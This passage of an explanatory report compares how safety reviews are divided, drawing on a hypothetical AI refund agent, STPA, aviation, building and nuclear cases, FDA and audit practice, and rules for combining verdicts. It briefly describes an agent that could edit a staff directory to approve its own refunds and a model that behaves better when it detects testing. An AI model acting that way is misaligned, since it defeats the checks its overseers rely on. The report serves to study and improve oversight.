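4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, such as false information, missing feedback or a faulty assumption.

The third step gives these results for the manager's approval:

| Problem with the approval | What could happen | Reviewers whose facts are needed |
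|---|---|---|
| It is missing | The agent pays without asking, and the live limit is off | Behaviour and governance |
| It is given wrongly | An automatic reply counts as approval | Behaviour and governance |
| It comes at the wrong time | The manager approves an old request after a fraudster has changed the account details | Threat and governance |
| It lasts too long | One approval also covers the customer's later refunds | All three |

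The diagram would also show that the agent can approve its own refunds. One arrow runs from the agent to the staff directory, because the agent can edit it. Another runs from the directory to the payment system, which uses the directory to recognise managers. The agent can therefore change the information that is supposed to limit it. A threat reviewer and a governance reviewer might each know about only one of these connections, but the analyst would see both.

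This is also more practical than checking every combination. A system with 20 components has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. If its diagram contains 25 commands, asking the four questions about each command requires 100 checks, although tracing the causes takes longer.

Researchers have started to try the method on advanced AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied it to a published scenario about controlling an AI agent inside a company, and found that the method could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. This was a paper exercise on a hypothetical system, so it doesn't show how many real hazards the method would find, or whether experienced reviewers would find them without it.

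The method has weaknesses that matter particularly for AI. Analysts have to explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, which is difficult when the controller is a language model whose reasons may not appear in its written reasoning. Their diagram can also omit connections that nobody designed. For example, a diagram drawn from the design of Codex might not have included the contact that OpenAI noticed between one user's agents, and the analysis would then have missed every hazard that depends on that contact.

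The diagram is harder to draw when the system extends beyond one company. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The shop can map its own agent completely and perhaps agree with the courier on what their agents may do to each other. If its agent starts dealing with unknown agents on the open internet, the shop can no longer find out what every arrow in the diagram leads to.

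## What happened when divided safety reviews failed in other fields?

Aircraft, tall buildings and factories also have several safety reviewers. After a serious accident, an official inquiry can often obtain internal documents and question witnesses, so the public may learn who checked what, and who only assumed that someone else had checked. In the following four accidents, several organisations had some responsibility for safety, but none of them stopped the hazard.

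### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as the fourth generation of an aircraft dating from the 1960s. Its flight control computer ran the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without pilot input. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that one MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 157. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that in both crashes MCAS forced the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was entering a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

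The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that had certified the MAX, asked an international team to examine the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) contains the team's findings, which show how Boeing and the FAA had divided the work:

- Boeing designed MCAS, analysed its hazards and wrote the certification documents.
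- Boeing employees to whom the FAA had delegated authority made a high percentage of the approvals.
- An FAA office supervised those employees and decided whatever the FAA had not delegated.
- Another FAA group was responsible for evaluating Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond.
- An FAA board evaluated the training that Boeing proposed for pilots.

The documents that reached the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function, and they were so long and fragmented that the team found it difficult to tell whether Boeing had fully shown compliance. The rule for modified aircraft requires a manufacturer to assess the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect, but not every interaction across the whole aircraft. The team concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule. It worked for separate changes but didn't adequately address their combined effects.

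MCAS also changed during certification. Boeing first designed it for a particular high-speed turn and later adapted it to stop the nose pitching up at low speeds, which made a relatively benign system much more aggressive. The certification documents were not kept up to date with these changes, and the analyses behind them did not identify how the new version might add to the crew's workload.

Each group also relied on something it had not confirmed. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would immediately counteract heavy forces on the controls by re-trimming the aircraft, but the crews in the two accidents did not respond that way. The FAA relied on Boeing's work without knowing enough about MCAS to judge it independently. The training board was not fully aware of MCAS because the description of it had been removed from the draft crew manual, so the board could not properly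 assess what pilots needed to learn.

The international team treated much of this as a communication problem and asked whether a cumbersome delegation process had stifled communication. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is harsher. It blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST reports that the committee also identified a culture of concealment.

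The two explanations call for different remedies. A better reporting channel helps an engineer who doesn't know whom to tell, but it does little about a manager who would prefer the regulator not to know. The international team found some evidence of both problems, including signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

Members of the team recommended that the FAA evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its pilots and maintenance crew. They also wanted the FAA to be told of all design changes, employ enough experienced specialists, and encourage manufacturers to have a safety group that is independent of the designers but can influence the design.

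The team also had a coverage gap. The FAA had asked it to consider whether the design was suitable for maintenance, but none of its members had the expertise to judge this. The team said so openly and recommended a separate study, which made it clear that the lack of findings on maintenance did not mean approval.

### The RAF Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the independent inquiry and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct.

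This was an interaction hazard, because the fire needed both a hot duct and spilled fuel near it, and it developed over about twenty years. The original manufacturer fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969, and its successor extended the system in about 1979. In about 1989, the successor added permanent refuelling equipment, which created the most likely source of the fuel.

From 2002, British military rules required a safety case for each type of aircraft. Three organisations worked on the safety case for the Nimrod. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, carried out the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the work and carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

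The safety case listed the duct as Hazard H73. But BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. When its staff handed over the work at meetings in 2004, they gave the impression that it was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained unresolved.

The other two organisations could have found this out by reading the reports. QinetiQ sent someone with an inadequate briefing to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The project team did not read them carefully, but also signed off the work and later classified the risk of fire from the duct as "Tolerable". QinetiQ had never clarified its role. The Independent quotes Haddon-Cave's complaint that QinetiQ failed to act as the ministry's independent "conscience".

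Nearly everyone also assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so a careful reading seemed unnecessary. That assumption should have been less convincing after a duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.

In his 2013 speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave described an organisation with so many safety committees that it was hard to tell who was responsible for what. He thought generalists had gained too much influence over engineering specialists. He also warned that a customer who outsources safety work must still understand it well enough to question the results.

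Haddon-Cave's inquiry recommended that the Ministry of Defence produce its own safety cases, make them shorter and more focused, and have an independent authority for military airworthiness. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010, according to the MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The government rejected his proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases".

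### Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in combustible cladding. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found that many of those involved had made errors at many points in the refurbishment.

The architect, Studio E, had specified zinc cladding. Dezeen, a design magazine, reports that the client later replaced it with an aluminium composite material to save money. Studio E told the inquiry that its role was to guide the building's appearance and that other parties were responsible for fire safety and compliance. The CIBSE Journal's *A disaster waiting to happen* reports that the inquiry found Studio E responsible for the design of the external wall and the choice of materials, and concluded that a reasonably competent architect would have recognised the danger.

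The project also had a fire engineer, Exova. According to Inside Housing's *What the Grenfell Tower Inquiry report said about the key players*, Exova drafted a fire safety strategy but never completed it, and nobody drafting it visited the tower. Staff at Harley, the cladding subcontractor, were unaware of the official fire safety guidance and did not understand the tests behind it.

Rydon, the main contractor, could have noticed that the fire strategy was unfinished. Construction Management's *Grenfell Inquiry* reports that Rydon instead chose not to retain Exova, the fire engineer, and did not consult the client about that decision. Rydon also failed to establish whether Harley, the cladding subcontractor, was competent, and relied inappropriately on building control, the local authority department that checks work against the building regulations. The inquiry found that building control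 had also failed.

So nobody properly assessed how the finished wall would behave in a fire, although the project had an architect, two contractors, a fire engineer and a public inspector. Exova's involvement may even have made things worse, because without a fire engineer on the project, someone might have asked who was checking the cladding. The inquiry's report, as quoted in the trade magazine Building, found that Exova's presence gave the client and designers "a false sense of security" and led some to believe that the fire risks had been fully dealt with.

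To unite divided responsibility in government, the Grenfell Inquiry recommended one regulator for the construction industry, reporting to one minister, according to Building's *Construction's day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry*.

### Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Most of them worked in the building's garment factories, which supplied foreign clothing companies. Within the previous few years, TÜV Rheinland had audited one of these factories, Phantom Tac, and Bureau Veritas had audited the New Wave factories for Loblaw, a Canadian retailer.

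These were social audits, which examine working conditions such as wages, hours, child labour and access to fire exits. They did not include an engineering assessment of the building. After the collapse, Loblaw said that the industry's standard audits did not cover construction. The auditors may therefore have carried out their brief correctly, while nobody working for the buyers checked whether the floors could carry the machines.

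Local officials were supposed to control what the owner built, but the upper floors lacked proper permission. The building was designed for shops and offices, not factories with heavy equipment and generators. Government investigators also blamed poor materials and unsuitable ground.

Scope was only part of the failure. Large cracks appeared the day before the collapse, and an engineer who saw them warned that the building was unsafe. A bank and the shops on the lower floors stayed closed the next morning, but factory managers ordered their employees back to work.

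The government's inquiry concentrated on punishment and recommended serious criminal charges against the building's owner and the factory owners. What inspectors examined changed mainly because of the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding agreement that clothing companies and trade unions made in May 2013. Under it, engineers inspected the structure of factory buildings as well as their fire and electrical safety.

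### Four kinds of failure

The four accidents have certain failures in common, although they took different forms:

| Accident | Scope no one owned | Reliance without checking | Information not passed on | Changed design not reviewed again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | MCAS as a complete function | The FAA relied on Boeing's analysis | The training board did not fully know about MCAS | MCAS became more aggressive |
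| Nimrod | None; the duct was on the list | QinetiQ and the project team signed off reports they had not properly read | BAE Systems hid the number of open hazards | Refuelling equipment joined an existing hot duct |
| Grenfell Tower | Fire safety of the cladding, in practice | Rydon relied on others and on building control | Manufacturers hid the results of fire tests | Composite panels replaced zinc |
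| Rana Plaza | The building's structure, in the buyers' audits | Buyers relied on audits of working conditions | Managers overrode the engineer's warning | The owner added floors and let factories move in |

A coverage map would help most when no one is responsible for checking a hazard. At Rana Plaza, a map that listed building collapse would have shown that the buyers' audits did not cover it. At Grenfell, the map would have been harder to fill in, because the architect and the inquiry disagreed about who was responsible. Asking each party to confirm its responsibilities in writing might have exposed that disagreement before anyone ordered the panels.

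The same kind of map would have been dangerously reassuring about the Nimrod, because it would have listed three organisations beside H73, one of them independent. The deception row in GPT-6 Astra's coverage map also lists three, including Apollo, which had only three days. A name in a cell shows that an organisation had a role, but not that it produced any evidence or read anyone else's.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the first organisation fails to deal with a serious hazard 20% of the time, and two others read its work and each independently catch half of its failures. The hazard then remains after all three reviews 5% of the time (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the other two sign without reading, it remains 20% of the time, but a customer who sees three signatures may still believe the figure is 5%. The customer may accept risks it would have refused had it seen only one signature.

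Information can fail to reach the people who need it for innocent reasons or because someone withholds it. There is some evidence of both at Boeing. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems withheld information deliberately. The two problems should be treated separately, because a shared database of findings contains only what people choose to enter. At Rana Plaza, the warning reached the factory managers, but no one had the power to keep the building closed.

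Design changes are difficult for a divided review because they may look small to the people making them. At Grenfell, someone managing a budget would see the new panels as a cheaper material, while a fire engineer would see that they changed how the wall would behave in a fire. The person who approves a change therefore has to know which specialists' conclusions depend on the part being changed, but is often not a specialist. AI developers face the same difficulty with configuration drift, and their changes can happen faster because editing a system prompt can take only a minute.

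### Would one reviewer have done better?

It would be easy to conclude from these accidents that dividing a safety review is dangerous. The details support a narrower conclusion.

If the Nimrod had had a single reviewer, the obvious choice would have been BAE Systems, which knew the aircraft best and did most of the original analysis, but BAE left hazard H73 unresolved. The project team and QinetiQ were meant to catch such failures, so the fault was that their checks overlapped with BAE's on paper but not in practice. Removing them would have saved money but would not have made the aircraft safer. More careful work by either a single reviewer or QinetiQ might have found the danger.

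One reviewer with full knowledge of MCAS would have had a better chance of catching the problem, because that person would have seen both the final version and its possible effects on the crew. But the assumption about how quickly pilots would react came from FAA guidance, which a single reviewer would probably have used too. The international team thought the standards on reaction times needed re-examining. It also found that the FAA employed very few experts in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, so a sole reviewer could easily have lacked that expertise.

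A single reviewer at Grenfell would still have had to deal with dishonest suppliers. Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding* reports that Arconic, which made the cladding panels, deliberately concealed how dangerous they were, and that Celotex, which made insulation, misled its customers. Someone relying on the manufacturers' claims could have approved the wall in good faith. But the inquiry expected a competent architect to recognise the danger, so it evidently didn't regard the deception as a complete excuse.

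Rana Plaza best supports having a reviewer with a wider scope, since even a brief visit by a structural engineer might have raised the alarm. A single auditor of working conditions would not have been enough. The buyers needed an additional specialist, and they needed to agree beforehand that a warning from that specialist would stop production.

### Pressure, hindsight and missing successes

All four cases involved commercial or financial pressure. The House committee listed production pressure among the main factors at Boeing. Haddon-Cave described a military logistics organisation trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years while safety lost priority. The client at Grenfell wanted cheaper cladding, and the factories at Rana Plaza had orders to deliver.

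Pressure might have caused these accidents however the review was organised. A manager short of time can skip a report from a colleague as easily as one from another company. But dividing a review may also create more points where pressure can weaken it. Boeing employed the people who approved its work on the FAA's behalf, and Rydon could stop using the fire engineer and keep the architect. These four cases can't separate the two effects, because none includes a similar project with the same division of work and less pressure.

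A more basic problem is that inquiries study only the projects that ended in accidents. Suppose 950 of 1,000 large projects divide their safety reviews, 50 use a single reviewer, and 2% of each group end in disaster. Someone who read only the inquiry reports would find that 19 of the 20 disasters followed a divided review, even though dividing the work made no difference to the risk.

Accidents alone don't show how often divided certification fails. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and notes that most aviation authorities delegate some of their work to industry. It also states that delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved. The low crash rate makes it hard to argue that divided certification usually fails, but it doesn't prove that such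 certification works well, because good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also help prevent crashes.

Hindsight also makes the right decision look easier than it was. The Nimrod investigators knew to look for hazard H73, but an engineer in 2004 had a long list of hazards and couldn't know which would matter. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. The physical evidence was limited because most of the wreckage disappeared, and the coroner disagreed with him about where the fuel came from. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, and H73 concerned the duct, so his conclusion doesn't depend much on where the fuel came from.

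It is harder to know what each party believed at the time. A company facing blame has good reason to say it thought someone else was responsible. Studio E may have believed that others were checking the cladding, or may have adopted that position after the fire. Contracts, emails and minutes from before an accident are better evidence of a misunderstanding than what the parties say afterwards.

Investigators could learn more by asking the same questions about projects that ended well. For example, they could take 20 aircraft modifications that never caused an accident and count how many independent advisers had signed reports without reading them. If many had, signing unread reports would be a poor predictor of disaster, though still bad practice. If almost none had, the Nimrod case would be much stronger evidence that the practice is linked to disaster.

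### How much carries over to AI?

The accidents show that these failures can happen even with an official regulator, formal roles and engineers who have decades of experience with similar systems. AI evaluation is newer and has fewer settled standards, so it would be surprising if it avoided them. The accidents can't show how often AI reviews fail in these ways, or whether a particular number of reviewers is best.

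AI reviews are easier to repair in some ways than reviews in these other fields. A developer can rerun thousands of simulated refunds overnight after changing a model, whereas nobody can cheaply rebuild a tower to repeat a fire test. In other ways they are harder to repair. A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, which a cladding panel can't do. An attacker may also search for the one weak point in a system, whereas a hot duct doesn't seek out leaking fuel.

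Reusing old evidence is a closer parallel. The international team found that Boeing had based MCAS on data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration without checking closely enough that they still applied. Anthropic also relied partly on its judgement of Claude Fable 5 when it assessed Claude Opus 5, although it did compare the two models. A reader would need to know which conclusions about Fable 5 carried over and what evidence showed that each still held.

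The assumption about pilots may be the most useful comparison for a system that depends on human approval. Boeing treated the crew as a safeguard that would respond immediately, but the real crews faced a difficult situation that may not have been anticipated during certification. The shop's $200 limit similarly works only if a manager reads each request and refuses the bad ones. A behaviour reviewer might test only whether the agent asks for approval, and a governance reviewer might check only that the manager has the authority to decide. One of them could test the safeguard by slipping 20 improper refund requests among the genuine ones during the busiest week of the year and counting how many the manager approves.

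## How do other fields divide a review and reach one decision?

Some regulators and auditors write down who will review what before they start, so that nobody has to work it out after an accident. Some also have written rules for deciding when their specialists disagree.

### Nuclear power

A company that wants to build or operate a nuclear power plant in the United States must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a safety analysis report. NRC staff review it using a public manual, the *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*. Each section of the manual has a primary reviewer, and many also have secondary reviewers and a list of interfaces, the points where one topic depends on another.

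Section 3.11, the NRC's *Environmental Qualification of Mechanical and Electrical Equipment* (2007), concerns equipment that has to keep working in the conditions an accident creates. For example, the motor of a cooling pump may have to run in hot steam and radiation. The section sets out four things:

1. Who reviews the topic. The group responsible for electrical equipment is the primary reviewer. The groups for instrumentation and control systems and for mechanical equipment are secondary reviewers.
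2. What they review. This includes equipment that shuts down or cools the reactor, equipment that operators use to start those functions, and anything whose failure could prevent them.
3. Which other sections matter. There are 12 entries, most with the number of the section or chapter where staff deal with the related question.
4. What counts as acceptable. The equipment must be able to do its job in all expected conditions for as long as necessary. Tests and analyses must demonstrate this for harsh conditions, and a quality assurance programme must confirm that the work was done properly.

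For the pump motor, the manual divides the questions like this:

| Question | Section |
|---|---|
| Will the motor work in heat, steam and radiation? | 3.11 |
| How much radiation could an accident release? | 15.0.3 |
| Which chemicals could reach the motor? | 6.5.2 |
| Can the ventilation keep the room within its limits? | 9.4.5 |
| Will the motor survive an earthquake? | 3.10 |
| Can the motor still drive the pump when it is hot? | 3.9.6 |

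The last question shows why the interfaces are useful. An electric motor may produce less turning force at high temperatures, so in a hot room it could keep running but be too weak to drive its pump. Someone who checked only the motor, or only the pump at normal temperatures, could miss this.

The NRC has also used experience from operating plants to close a gap between topics. Electrical boxes above the flood level can fill with water if moisture gets in and they have no drain holes. A flood specialist might reasonably ignore them, so the NRC asks the Section 3.11 reviewer to look for drain holes or evidence that the equipment works under water.

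Reviewers also need to agree exactly where one topic ends. Section 3.11 leaves instruments in "mild" conditions to another chapter. A draft update, the NRC's *Environmental Qualification of Mechanical and Electrical Equipment* (2017), defines mild as a total radiation dose below 10 gray for electronics and below 100 gray for other equipment. A room at 50 gray would therefore be mild for a motor but harsh for its electronic controls. If two reviewers agreed only that one of them would take the "mild" rooms, each might leave the controls to the other.

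*NRR Office Letter No. 800* (Murley, 1987) set out the rules for NRC staff maintaining the manual. Each section's primary branch kept overall responsibility for it, even when another branch did most of the revision. A secondary branch contributed expertise that the primary branch lacked.

Murley also limited how far staff could depart from the manual. A reviewer could skip part of a section, perhaps because the design resembled one the NRC had recently reviewed, but needed management approval and had to record the scope and depth of the review. A company could depart from the manual's way of meeting the regulations, but it had to list every difference. If the staff accepted a difference, they had to give their reasons in an explicit finding.

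Even a detailed system like this contains mistakes. The NRC's *Primary, Secondary, and Review Interface SRP Update Review Responsibilities* (2017) lists who keeps each section up to date, often with a reason. For example, hydrologists lead the section on floods, and weather specialists check the rainfall figures. But for Section 3.11, it lists one branch as both primary and secondary reviewer, with a note that this branch is not the lead. In the 2017 draft of Section 3.11, the entry on chemicals names the responsible reviewer but stops mid-sentence, before stating what that reviewer should determine.

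The NRC has also changed the number of secondary reviewers for Section 3.11. An early version, *Environmental Design of Mechanical and Electrical Equipment*, had four. A later one, *Environmental Qualification of Mechanical and Electrical Equipment*, had none. The 2007 version had two, and the 2017 draft added a third for radiation. The table supports that addition, because the regulation names radiation as a condition to consider and the radiation specialists produce figures that the equipment reviewer needs.

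The NRC's *Interfaces for Standard Designs*, which covers how a standard plant design fits the parts that a particular site still has to specify, lists every branch except quality assurance as the primary reviewer. That makes sense because any specialist could find a mismatch. But it loses the main advantage of a primary reviewer, which is that one group knows it will have to answer for the result.

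### Drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives each new drug application to a team of specialists in fields such as medicine, statistics, toxicology and manufacturing. According to the FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities*, these specialists decide whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and whether the labelling is appropriate. Each discipline also has its own checklist for deciding whether an application is good enough to review.

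Answering the question about benefits and risks takes more than one discipline. In an invented example, a toxicologist sees slight liver damage in animals, a statistician sees a few abnormal liver tests in patients, and a pharmacologist sees that a common painkiller doubles the level of the drug in the blood. Each might call their own finding minor, but together the findings suggest that taking both medicines could be dangerous.

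The FDA has therefore moved towards what it calls an integrated assessment. Hearns-Stewart (2021) describes it as interdisciplinary and organised around issues, mainly those that affect the judgement of benefit and risk. The FDA also wanted better communication within the team, more efficient reviews and a clearer explanation of its decisions.

A cross-discipline team leader and a regulatory project manager lead the review together. FDA slides published by DIA, an association for people who work in drug development, describe their job:

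1. They make sure that the specialists keep a shared list of issues up to date.
2. They use the list to choose the topics for joint meetings. There is no fixed number of meetings, because that depends on the issues.
3. After a meeting, the project manager may ask the company for more information.
4. The team also meets at set points in the middle of the review and towards the end.

The project manager writes the regulatory history in the final document, so the specialists can concentrate on the science. The shared list is probably the easiest part to copy. In the liver example, the toxicologist would enter the animal result as an open issue, and the other two could add what they knew before anyone decided it was minor.

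The change also has disadvantages. A joint document can hide how a specialist's view changed. Suppose the toxicologist first wanted to reject the drug and then gave way in a meeting. A reader of the agreed text could not tell whether new evidence had persuaded her or she had been outnumbered. Early discussion can also make the specialists' errors less independent, because one person's confident explanation may stop the others from looking further.

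The FDA's *New Drugs Regulatory Program Modernization* (2020) records a public workshop where the agency discussed the new process with outsiders. Hearns-Stewart's list of goals includes keeping rigorous assessments by each discipline, which partly answers the objection. The answer would be stronger if specialists recorded their own conclusions before the joint discussion and readers could see both the individual and joint conclusions.

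### Financial audit

When a company has subsidiaries in several countries, one accounting firm often audits the group while other firms audit some of the subsidiaries. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. It strengthened its rules for this arrangement in June 2022 because the other firms had become more important as companies' operations spread around the world.

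The lead auditor normally supervises the other firms. Its duties include checking the other auditors' knowledge, skill and independence, and telling them in writing about every risk of material misstatement it has identified at their location, according to *PCAOB amends requirements for audits involving other auditors*, a summary by the accounting firm RSM. The other auditors must supply certain documentation about their work, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2022).

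Telling the specialists about the risks is useful because most reviews concentrate on what specialists report to the lead. For example, a lead assessor for the refund agent might already know from the shop's manager that the agent can edit the staff directory. The threat reviewer would need that fact before designing any attacks, but could easily finish the review without learning it.

The lead auditor can instead divide responsibility openly with another firm, which it then does not supervise. CPA Practice Advisor reports that this is uncommon. The PCAOB's *AS 1206* sets the conditions:

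- The lead auditor tells the other firm in writing that it plans to divide responsibility.
- The other firm confirms in writing that it is independent and has the necessary licence.
- The other firm states that it followed PCAOB standards, and the lead auditor satisfies itself that the firm knows the relevant rules.
- The lead auditor makes sure that someone tests how the subsidiary's accounts combine with the rest of the group's.
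- The lead auditor's report names the other firm and discloses how large a part of the company that firm audited, for example as a percentage of total assets.

The fourth condition deals with errors that neither firm would find alone. Suppose a subsidiary sells $10 million of goods to its parent company. The subsidiary correctly records a sale, and the parent correctly records a purchase. But the group has sold nothing to anyone outside it, so it must remove the $10 million when it combines the accounts. Even perfect audits of the two separate companies would not show whether it had done so.

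If the lead auditor has doubts about the other firm's qualifications or work, it can't divide responsibility. It must then audit the subsidiary itself as far as necessary, qualify or withhold its opinion, or withdraw from the job. When it does divide responsibility, the PCAOB's model report states that the opinion on the subsidiary is "based solely on the report of Firm ABC". The PCAOB's earlier standard, *AS 1205*, explained that a reference to another auditor indicates divided responsibility, not reservations on the lead auditor's part.

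This lets investors know in advance who is responsible for each part. At Grenfell Tower, the architect and the inquiry disagreed after the fire about who had been responsible for the cladding. However, naming the other firm doesn't show that its work was good. The lead auditor also loses the chance to notice problems while supervising that work, which may be why the PCAOB attaches so many conditions.

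Under ISA 600 (Revised), the main international standard for group audits, the group auditor is responsible for the whole opinion, including work by the firms that audit subsidiaries. It must be involved enough in their work to justify the opinion, and its report may not refer to them unless a law or regulation requires it. Because the group auditor can't tell investors that a mistake was another firm's, it has a stronger reason to check the other firms' work than under the American option, but investors learn less about who did that work.

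### Assurance maps

Unlike the NRC, a company's internal auditors deal with checks that nobody planned together, so they first have to find out which checks already exist. They can use an assurance map, which lists the main risks in rows and the people who check them in columns. The columns usually follow the "three lines" of a company: the managers who run an activity, the risk and compliance staff who oversee them, and the internal auditors. There may be another column for outsiders.

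This invented map is for a furniture retailer:

| Risk | Managers | Risk and compliance staff | Internal audit | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse fire | Weekly walk-round | Annual drill | None | Insurer's visit in March |
| Payroll fraud | Monthly sign-off | None | Tested 40 payments in May | Financial auditor's sample |
| Unsafe cots | Supplier's certificate | Reads the certificate | None | None known |

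The warehouse has three kinds of checks, but a fire safety expert would still want to know what the insurer looked at. The cots appear to have two checks, but both depend on the same certificate. If the supplier tested a different model, nobody would notice. A map that used only ticks would make the cots look almost as well covered as the warehouse, so each cell should give the evidence and its date.

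The internal auditors can then decide what to change. They might drop one of the payroll checks and pay a laboratory to test a cot. They also need someone to update the map, because the insurer's visit last year is weak evidence about a warehouse that has since started storing batteries.

### Do these procedures work?

There is little evidence on whether secondary reviewers help catch errors. The NRC's manual and its updates describe what reviewers should do, but they do not compare the errors that staff missed with and without secondary reviewers. The changes to Section 3.11 could in principle allow that comparison, since the number of secondary reviewers fell from four to none and later rose again. But plant designs and regulations changed over the same decades, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of the reviewers.

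The FDA has extended its integrated template to all applications for drugs with a new active ingredient and to original applications for biological medicines. It reports that this and other reforms have had a positive impact. Wider use suggests that FDA managers found the template practical, but it doesn't show that the agency now makes fewer mistakes. Better evidence would compare how often, before and after the template was introduced, the FDA approved a drug and only later discovered serious side effects that were already visible in the application.

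Finance provides more direct, discouraging evidence. In March 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote in *Responsibilities of Lead Auditors to Conduct High-Quality Audits When Involving Other Auditors* that it continued to see shortcomings in how lead auditors planned, supervised and evaluated other auditors' work, even when the firms belonged to the same international network. Some lead auditors had used firms that did a substantial part of the audit without the required registration, which should be quite easy to check.

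The SEC's criticism shows that appointing a lead is not enough if the lead fails to do the job. It does not show that the 2022 reforms failed, because they apply only to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2024). The PCAOB can at least inspect and punish auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

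Assurance maps plausibly help, since a company can't fix a gap it doesn't know about. But the argument for them rests mainly on that reasoning, and a map could reduce safety if managers trusted it too much.

### Combining the verdicts

Even if every specialist does a good job, someone has to combine their findings into one decision. Suppose the governance review gives the refund agent 90 points out of 100, the behaviour review gives it 85 and the threat review gives it 20. The average is 65, so the agent passes if the threshold is 60, despite its low threat score. If the other two scores stayed the same, it would pass even with a threat score of 5.

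Averaging works well when several people measure the same thing, because their random errors partly cancel out, but here the reviewers have measured different things. Excellent record-keeping doesn't make it harder for a fraudster to empty the shop's account. A minimum score for each review, as in GOVLLM, would prevent this mistake, but it would also make the average work almost like a veto.

A veto lets each specialist block the system alone, so good results elsewhere can't hide a serious failure. But false alarms add up. If each of three specialists wrongly objects to 10% of safe systems, and their errors are independent, together they will block 27% of safe systems (1 − 0.9³). If they all wrongly objected to the same systems, the figure would stay at 10%.

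The shop could also require two objections, or have a lead investigate each objection and decide. To compare these rules using invented figures, suppose that an unsafe system has one serious flaw, in one specialist's field. That specialist objects 80% of the time. The other two don't see the flaw and each object 10% of the time, as they would with a safe system. The lead dismisses 80% of mistaken objections and 10% of sound ones.

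| Rule | Safe systems blocked | Unsafe systems blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any specialist can veto | 27% | 84% |
| Two of three must object | 3% | 15% |
| The lead investigates and decides | 6% | 73% |

Requiring two objections is a poor rule for specialists, for the same reason that a majority vote is. The choice between the veto and the lead depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to block a safe one. If one system in ten is unsafe, the veto is better only when releasing an unsafe system is at least 18 times as bad. That is less likely to be true of an agent that might send a rude email, but it could easily be true of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, especially since a developer can fix or retest a blocked system.

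The result also depends heavily on the lead. If commercial pressure made the lead dismiss half of the sound objections, the share of unsafe systems blocked would fall from 73% to 42%. A veto protects better against a weak lead, but it puts the same commercial pressure on the specialists. A specialist who knows that one objection will stop a valuable product may hesitate to object, or may object to everything for fear of blame.

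None of these rules covers a hazard that nobody has reported. When the refund agent treated a manager's automatic reply as approval, all three reviewers could have given it high scores and had no reason to veto it. The lead might have noticed the problem by comparing their findings, but only if the lead's job included more than settling objections.

Another approach is to have an author defend a written argument against reviewers' objections. The author states a claim, such as "the agent never pays more than $200 without a person's approval", and lists the evidence for it. The reviewers then try to find a case in which the claim would be false. Acknowledging an objection is not enough, so the author must provide evidence that it is wrong, change the system, or name the person who accepts the remaining risk.

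This makes interaction hazards easier to find, because the claim about the $200 limit depends on the agent, the payment system and the manager. It also leaves a record that later readers can check. NRC staff do part of this when they write down why they accept a departure from the manual.

But a written argument takes time, and a skilful writer can make a weak answer look convincing. The method also still needs a lead to decide whether each answer is good enough. Others signed the Nimrod safety case although many hazards were still "Open". A rule against open objections would have exposed this, but people under pressure might have marked the objections closed without resolving them.

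A sensible combination would use a veto for a few severe hazards agreed in advance, and a lead's written decision for everything else. It would use averages only for repeated measurements of the same thing.

### Recording dissent

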